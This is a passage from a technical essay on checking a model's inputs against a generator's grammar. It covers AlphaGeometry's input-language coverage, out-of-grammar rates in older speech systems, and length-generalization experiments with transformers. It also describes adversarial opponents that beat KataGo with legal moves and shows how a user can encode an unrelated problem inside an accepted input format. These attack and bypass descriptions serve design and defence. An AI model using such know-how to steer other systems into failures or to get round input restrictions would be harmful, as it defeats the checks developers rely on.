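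| Out of 50 problems | AlphaGeometry | AlphaGeometry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not expressible | 17 | 6 |
| Expressible but unsolved | 6 | 2 |
| Solved | 27 | 42 |

For both systems, about three quarters of the failures came from the limits of the input language. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 84% of all the problems, and 95% of those that its input language could express. The six problems that the language could not express involve features such as inequalities or a variable number of points.

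Users lose more problems if they start from ordinary English. When Chervonyi and colleagues tested the language model Gemini as a translator, it translated 33 of the 44 expressible problems correctly, so only about two thirds of the full 50 would reach the solver in the right form.

An exact gate might reject problems that the input language allows. The training generator builds its diagrams step by step, while AlphaGeometry 2 also accepts problems that fix a point by three or more conditions at once, which are probably outside the generator's support. AlphaGeometry 2 can safely try them because its symbolic engine derives every step of the proof, so a poor suggestion from the language model wastes time but does not produce a false theorem. A model that answers directly has no such check. The coverage figures don't measure how the model would do on problems the language excludes, since nobody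 could enter them.

Newer systems no longer depend on this language. At the 2024 olympiad, Google DeepMind still used AlphaGeometry 2 for the geometry problem, and experts translated the other five by hand for its companion system, AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* explains that many geometry questions had been impractical to state in Lean because of gaps in its geometry library. In 2025, a version of Gemini scored 35 of 42 points on the whole contest. In July 2026, systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored all 42, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). Xiaohongshu stated that the rules barred human intervention during the test, which would exclude translation by hand. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that four more models got full marks, but in an investor's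 own test, graded by AI.

### Out-of-grammar rates in speech systems

Older voice systems accepted only phrases that a context-free grammar allowed. In *Handling Out-of-Grammar Commands in Mobile Speech Interaction Using Backoff Filler Models*, Paek, Gandhe and colleagues (2007) measured how often users said something else to Microsoft's Voice Command, a system for operating a phone by speech. They had a service transcribe recordings from 204 users, then ran the grammar's parser on the text of 5,061 commands. The parser rejected 1,361 of them, or 26.9%.

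About 60% of the rejected commands contained a name or other value that the grammar did not list. Often the user had asked for "Rich" when the address book had "Richard", or for a contact who was not in it. Some commands were rejected only because transcribers had misspelled foreign names, so the true rate was somewhat lower. Another 14% of the rejected commands had an extra word, such as "phone" in "on mobile phone".

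Some of these commands still worked in use. A speech recognizer selects the allowed phrase that best fits the sound, so the system can ignore a stray word but can also carry out the wrong command. A gate that checks text exactly would reject these commands.

In *Enhancing commercial grammar-based applications using robust approaches to speech understanding*, Hébert (2007) examined two telephone services, one for an internet provider and one for public transport. Each received about 50,000 calls a day from the general public. The table leaves out recordings that contained only noise.

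| Question to the caller | Phrases in the grammar | Spoken answers | Outside the grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet provider: main menu | 350 | 4,789 | 610 (12.7%) |
| Transport: main menu | 19 | 3,052 | 300 (9.8%) |
| Transport: place of departure | 20,486 | 8,289 | 1,088 (13.1%) |
| Transport: passengers | 32,332 | 2,246 | 426 (19.0%) |
| Transport: time of departure | 4,102 | 1,094 | 272 (24.9%) |

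In total, 2,696 of the callers' 19,470 answers (13.8%) fell outside the grammars, even though each question specified the kind of answer expected. Larger grammars did not reliably cover more answers. The smallest, with 19 phrases, missed the lowest share, and the largest missed almost one in five. People can state a time or describe a group of travellers in many ways, so questions about these need far more phrases than a menu does.

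The rate also depends on who the users are. Hébert notes that earlier researchers expected people to learn a system's phrases with practice, and considers this reasonable for experienced or captive users but not for the general public. A gated model's rate could be near zero if its inputs come from other programs, or worse than that of these telephone services if it serves first-time visitors, so neither study can be used to estimate it.

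Both studies also tested ways to reduce the losses. Hébert kept the grammars but used them only to pick out meaningful fragments of an answer, which cut the number of uncovered answers by 31%. Paek and colleagues applied the strict grammar first and fell back on a looser one that allowed unknown sounds around the important words. This lowered the rate of misunderstood out-of-grammar commands by 35%. It also let the system respond to "Telephone Bob" by asking whether the user meant "call Bob". A gate could likewise suggest a valid input and wait for the user to confirm it, which avoids the danger of silent repairs.

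Voice assistants have since largely moved from fixed phrases to statistical and neural models. Nuance sold many of the older systems, and its *Adding natural language capabilities* describes out-of-grammar errors as the biggest challenge that natural-language methods address.

Widening the grammar helps only up to a point. In Paek, Gandhe and Chickering, in *Rapidly Deploying Grammar-Based Speech Applications with Active Learning and Back-off Grammars*, the researchers cut the Voice Command grammar down to the most common phrasing for each rule, then extended it in rounds using transcripts of commands that had failed. They measured the results on commands they had set aside:

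| Transcripts used | Commands outside the grammar | Commands understood correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.1% | 46.8% |
| 590 | 31.9% | 70.6% |
| 1,000 | 31.3% | 69.1% |
| 1,393 | 31.0% | 66.9% |

The first round brought most of the benefit. After that, coverage hardly improved and accuracy fell, perhaps because the recognizer had more phrases to confuse with one another.

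## Controlled experiments on accuracy inside and outside the grammar

If an exact gate accepts an input, the generator could have produced it, but the model may still answer incorrectly. The best evidence on accuracy comes from experiments in which researchers controlled how the test inputs related to the training data. None of the experiments below put a grammar gate in front of a trained model, so they provide only indirect evidence about gates.

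### Same support, different density

Voigt and colleagues ran the most complete of these experiments, using the 7 million arithmetic expressions from the running example. They gave each expression 32 coordinates for its structure, based on which small pieces its parse tree contains, and another 32 for its behaviour, based on the shape of its graph. Two expressions can be close in one set of coordinates and far apart in the other.

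They split the expressions into 80% for training and 20% for testing, then drew training sets of a million and test sets of 1,000 in three ways. They sampled evenly over structures, evenly over behaviours, or evenly over distinct functions, and they call the last method diverse. A model received 1,000 pairs of numbers and had to write an expression that fitted all of them. The score, pass@1, is the share of problems solved in a single attempt, averaged over five runs.

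| Training set | Diverse test | Behaviour test | Structure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Even over behaviours | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Even over structures | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

Diverse sampling raised accuracy on unfamiliar test sets from about 10% to about 19%. The gain is clearest on the structure test, which was unfamiliar to both the behaviour model, which scored 10.6%, and the diverse model, which scored 19.5%. The gain over the structure model is smaller, since that model scored 15.5% on the diverse test.

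A gate that checks membership in this support would treat all three test sets the same, but the model's accuracy ranged from 9.9% to 30.5%, depending on how often similar expressions appeared in its training data.

Even these scores may overstate the models' ability. The training and test sets contained different expressions, but two expressions can compute the same function, as x and x + x − x do, so a model could have seen a test function in training, written another way. Voigt and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the shortest expression for each function. The best score fell from 30.5% to 2.4%, and the diverse model scored under 1% on every test. They attribute the drop to the removal of alternative expressions, but the new training sets were also only a tenth as large.

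### Outside the training region

In a second experiment, Voigt and colleagues found the centre of each set of coordinates and drew a boundary around the 80% of expressions nearest to it. They trained models only on expressions inside the boundary, then tested them on new expressions inside and outside it.

| Boundary based on | Attempts | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 1 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
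| Behaviour | 10 | 35.9% | 36.6% |
| Structure | 1 | 18.8% | 13.0% |
| Structure | 10 | 41.6% | 30.5% |

Unfamiliar behaviour made no difference, but unfamiliar structure lowered single-attempt accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, a relative drop of just over 30%. Larger models were more accurate both inside and outside the grammar, but the gap between the two was wider.

Every expression outside the boundary still obeys the four grammar rules, the six-operator cap and the filter, so a gate that checked only these would accept them all. A developer could add a check that computes an expression's coordinates and measures its distance from the centre. The gate would then reject the structures on which the model does worst, but the model would still fail on about four in five of the problems the gate accepted.

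The expressions in this experiment are the model's outputs, and a model that does poorly at generating an unfamiliar structure might still process one well as input. An input gate for this model would also be odd, because to decide whether the generator could have produced 1,000 pairs of numbers, the gate would have to find an expression among the 7 million that fits them, which is the model's own task.

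A recognizer on the output side would not have caught many errors either. Invalid syntax caused only about 20 to 26 failures per 1,000 test problems. Most wrong answers were valid expressions, often with graphs close to the correct graph.

Distance from the training data was more informative than validity. When the test set was unfamiliar, the problems that models solved were closer on average to a training expression than the ones they failed. The diverse test showed almost no such difference, so distance would not have helped identify the failures there.

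### Longer strings than in training

The simplest kind of unfamiliar valid string is one longer than any in the training data. Researchers can easily test models on such strings using formal languages, because a short program can compute the right answer at any length.

*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* reports experiments in which transformers classified strings as inside or outside a language. The models were trained on a million strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on 2,000 strings of up to 500. Many of the invalid strings were valid ones with a few random edits. The table gives the best result from three versions of the architecture with five training runs each.

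| Language | Best trained model | Exact method |
|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's | 94% | One counter |
| Balanced brackets, one type | 86% | One counter |
| Balanced brackets, two types | 87% | A stack |
| Even-length palindromes | 72% | Comparing letters from both ends |
| True logical formulas, ordinary notation | 81% | Evaluating with a stack |
| True logical formulas, operators last | 75% | Evaluating with a stack |

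Each exact method is right on every string and takes time proportional to its length.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) used stricter scoring. It trained models on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. For brackets, a model had to predict after every symbol which symbols could come next, and an answer counted only if the whole sequence was right. With one type of bracket and no limit on depth, one of 135 trained models stayed above 90% at every size, and none did with two types.

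Their models also failed to learn parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. With eight bits and 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training data itself was between 49.7% and 59.1%. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, and a two-state automaton computes parity at any length.

Transformers generalize to longer strings on some languages. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) tested them on recognizing strings whose letter counts met a threshold. On strings longer than those in training, accuracy was at least 93.8% for one family of these languages and above 96% for another.

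Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, worked out which regular languages behave this way. It depends on whether the language can be expressed in C-RASP, a small programming language that carries information along a string only by counting the positions so far that meet some condition. They trained transformers to track the state of a finite automaton on 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols. On languages that C-RASP can express, accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training length. On the others it collapsed, usually soon after 50 symbols. These figures are favourable because Yang and colleagues chose the settings that did best on the longest strings and plotted the best run for each language.

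C-RASP can express some languages but not others that look much like them. For example, it can express the strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, but not those built from ab and aabb. In the second language, the beginnings a and aab both leave one a unmatched, but only the first can be followed by another a. Counting can't distinguish these two cases in a long string.

Yang and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether C-RASP can express a given regular language. A developer could run it on a generator's language before training to see whether long inputs are likely to cause errors. A language that C-RASP can express may still be hard to learn, since the models in the table reached only 86% on balanced brackets of one type, which C-RASP can express.

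### Why a trained recognizer is a poor gate

The results above are one reason to use a parser as the gate instead of training a second model to do it. A recognizer that is 86% accurate on brackets would make many false accepts and false rejects, and its error rate could change as inputs grew longer.

Transformers can usually represent the rules they fail to follow. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, construct transformers that follow layered, non-recursive grammars, with the number of layers proportional to the grammar's depth. But their proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

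The known constructions for general context-free grammars also require a lot of computation. For an input of n tokens, *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* repeats some layers on the order of log n times and adds on the order of n⁶ blank symbols to the input as working space. For 100 tokens, n⁶ is a trillion, whereas CYK tests 166,650 split points. Unambiguous grammars need on the order of n³ blanks, or a million for 100 tokens, but the layers repeat more times.

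A trained recognizer is also hard to check. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* that verifying transformers is undecidable. A lemma in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) offers a way around this in principle, because it shows that two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on all strings if they agree on every string up to a certain length. However, the number of strings to compare grows exponentially with that length.

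Recognizers learned from data can be exact if they take the form of explicit rules. Jiang and colleagues developed a method that searches for a C-RASP program that fits a set of example strings, and a way to check with existing verification software whether two such programs accept the same language. Learning and checking together took at most 300 seconds on each of their benchmarks, although the check cannot succeed for every program. Their C-RASP program for balanced brackets has four rules:

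```
opens   = number of [ so far
closes  = number of ] so far
broken  = closes > opens
valid   = broken has never been true, and opens = closes
```

This program is right at every length, on the same kind of language where the trained transformers reached 86%.

*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) compares a learned rule with trained networks. Each string was a series of shuffles of five objects, and the task was to give the arrangement after every shuffle. All methods learned from 10,000 strings of up to 40 shuffles. A looped transformer, which repeats the same layers once per symbol, got 68.2% of strings entirely right at length 40 and none at length 1,000. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time, got 99.9% right at length 40 and 85.8% at length 1,000. The learned rule forbade any combination of state, symbol and next state that never occurred in training, and it made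 no errors at any length. This works only if the training data contains every permitted combination, which is realistic when there are only 120 arrangements. A developer who has the generator's code does not need to learn the rule.

### Legal positions that defeat a superhuman player

Random tests estimate how often a model fails on typical inputs. An attacker can instead search for valid inputs on which it fails.

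Go has a kind of exact gate, because a short program can check whether a move is legal. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself under these rules. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train it. These opponents won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and more than 97% when it searched enough to be superhuman.

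These opponents won by steering games into legal positions that KataGo evaluated incorrectly. They play Go poorly enough to lose to amateurs. The strategy also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn it and win consistently. A legality check would have accepted all of these games.

The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained on such games as a defence against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites a later forum post that calls KataGo only partially resistant to cyclic groups, the ring-shaped formations of stones behind one of the attacks. It also cites ResTNet, a defence that adds a transformer to the network.

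*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a similar test for models that continue chess games. At each turn, an adversary plays the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. The developer of a gated model could search the grammar in the same way for accepted strings on which the model makes errors.

### How rare an accepted input can be

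As nesting gets deeper, valid inputs quickly become too rare to appear in training. Suppose a generator writes nested brackets and, at each step, adds another level with probability 1/2. The probability of at least d levels is 1/2^d. The table shows how many examples with at least d levels to expect among ten million.

| Levels, at least | Probability | Expected examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 9,766 |
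| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 9.5 |
| 23 | 1 in 8,388,608 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,073,741,824 | 0.009 |

An example of depth 30 comes up about once in a billion samples, so a training set of ten million has a 99% chance of containing none. An exact gate must still accept inputs of that depth when they belong to the grammar.

The developer can add a depth limit to the gate. If at least 1,000 training examples must be at the limit or deeper, the deepest limit for a set of ten million is 13 levels, which 1,221 examples should reach. The parser counts open brackets and rejects the input when the count reaches 14. A length limit is simpler, because the gate only has to count tokens.

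With such a limit, the gate is no longer exact for the original generator. It adds no false accepts, but it wrongly rejects every valid input nested deeper than 13 levels. Only one in 16,384 of the generator's samples is that deep, but the share could be far higher among users' inputs if users tend to have deeply nested problems. The developer can make the gate exact again by putting the same limit into the generator before training.

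Limits of this kind catch only one sort of rarity. A short, shallow string can still be rare if it combines several unlikely choices.

### Computing a string's probability

The inside algorithm computes the probability that a context-free generator produces a given string. It fills the same table as CYK, but each cell holds a probability for each nonterminal. I(A, i, j) is the probability that A produces tokens i to j.

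- For a single token, I(A, i, i) is the probability of the rule A → wᵢ.
- For a longer stretch, I(A, i, j) is the sum, over all rules A → B C and all split points k, of the rule's probability times I(B, i, k) times I(C, k + 1, j).

The example is x − x × x under the arithmetic grammar in normal form, with every choice equally likely and no cap. A single x has probability 1/3 as an expression, and each operator has probability 1/4. As an operator with its right-hand operand, "− x" therefore has probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. The first three tokens, "x − x", form an expression through the rule E → E R with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/12 = 1/108.

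The whole string can be split at two places, one for each parse tree, and each split contributes 1/3,888, for a total of 1/1,944. The running time is cubic, as for CYK. Programs usually store logarithms because the probabilities of long strings become too small for ordinary floating-point numbers.

Conditions applied outside the grammar also change the probabilities of expressions. If the generator discards any expression with more than six operators and draws again, it discards about 29% of its draws, so the probability of every remaining expression rises by a factor of about 1.4. A filter has a similar effect, but the developer usually has to sample expressions to estimate how much it removes.

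Rejecting every string below a fixed probability, such as one in a million, works badly for the arithmetic generator. Even the most likely expressions with five operators, which are five nested functions, each come up only about once in 1.6 million draws. The gate would therefore reject every expression with five or six operators. These make up about 7% of the capped generator's output before filtering, or some 70,000 examples in a training set of a million. Each long expression is rare because there are so many of them, but the model has been trained on plenty of similar ones.

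Comparing a string with others of the same length makes more sense. The developer draws fresh samples from the generator, computes their probabilities and, for each length, sets the threshold so that 99% of the samples pass. The gate then wrongly rejects about 1% of the generator's output. It works like a statistical detector, though its score comes from the generator's rules.

### Valid form, different purpose

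People can often write one problem in the language of another, so a gate that restricts an input's form can't restrict what the input means to its sender.

The arithmetic grammar already allows this on a small scale. Its rules contain no numbers, but Voigt and colleagues point out that x − x is always 0 and exp(x − x) is always 1. A user who wants x + 1 can therefore write x + exp(x − x), which takes three operators.

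Logical formulas can encode far more. Suppose a developer trains a specialist model on random satisfiability problems. Each input is a list of clauses, such as "p or not q or r", and the model must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause is true. The gate checks that each clause has three different variables, any of which may be negated.

Now suppose a user wants to colour a map of Australia's six states and the Northern Territory with three colours, so that no two neighbours match. The user can write this as a formula:

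1. Each region gets three variables, one per colour, which makes 21. The variable SA-red, for example, means that South Australia is red.
2. Each region gets one clause stating that it has a colour, such as "SA-red or SA-green or SA-blue". That makes seven clauses.
3. Each of the nine borders needs one condition per colour, such as "not SA-red or not Victoria-red". That makes 27 conditions with two variables each.
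4. The gate requires three variables per clause, so the user adds a dummy variable d and writes each condition twice, once with "or d" and once with "or not d". Whatever value d has, one of the two clauses still enforces the condition.

The resulting formula has 22 variables and 61 clauses. If the generator can draw formulas of that size, this one is in its support, so an exact gate has to accept it. Any values that satisfy the formula give a valid colouring of the map.

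A probability threshold would not catch it either. If the generator draws each clause independently, with all clauses equally likely, the map has the same probability as any other list of 61 clauses over 22 variables. A detector would have to examine its pattern, such as how often each variable occurs, and a user could disguise much of that by adding more dummy variables and clauses.

The same holds for any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, including timetables, circuit tests and searches for a secret key, as long as the formula stays within the generator's size limits. A developer cannot use a grammar to block one of these uses of a satisfiability specialist.

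The specialist might not colour the map correctly, because it was trained on random formulas and this one has a regular structure. But a short program can determine whether a proposed colouring is right by checking it against all 61 clauses, which no check on the input can do.
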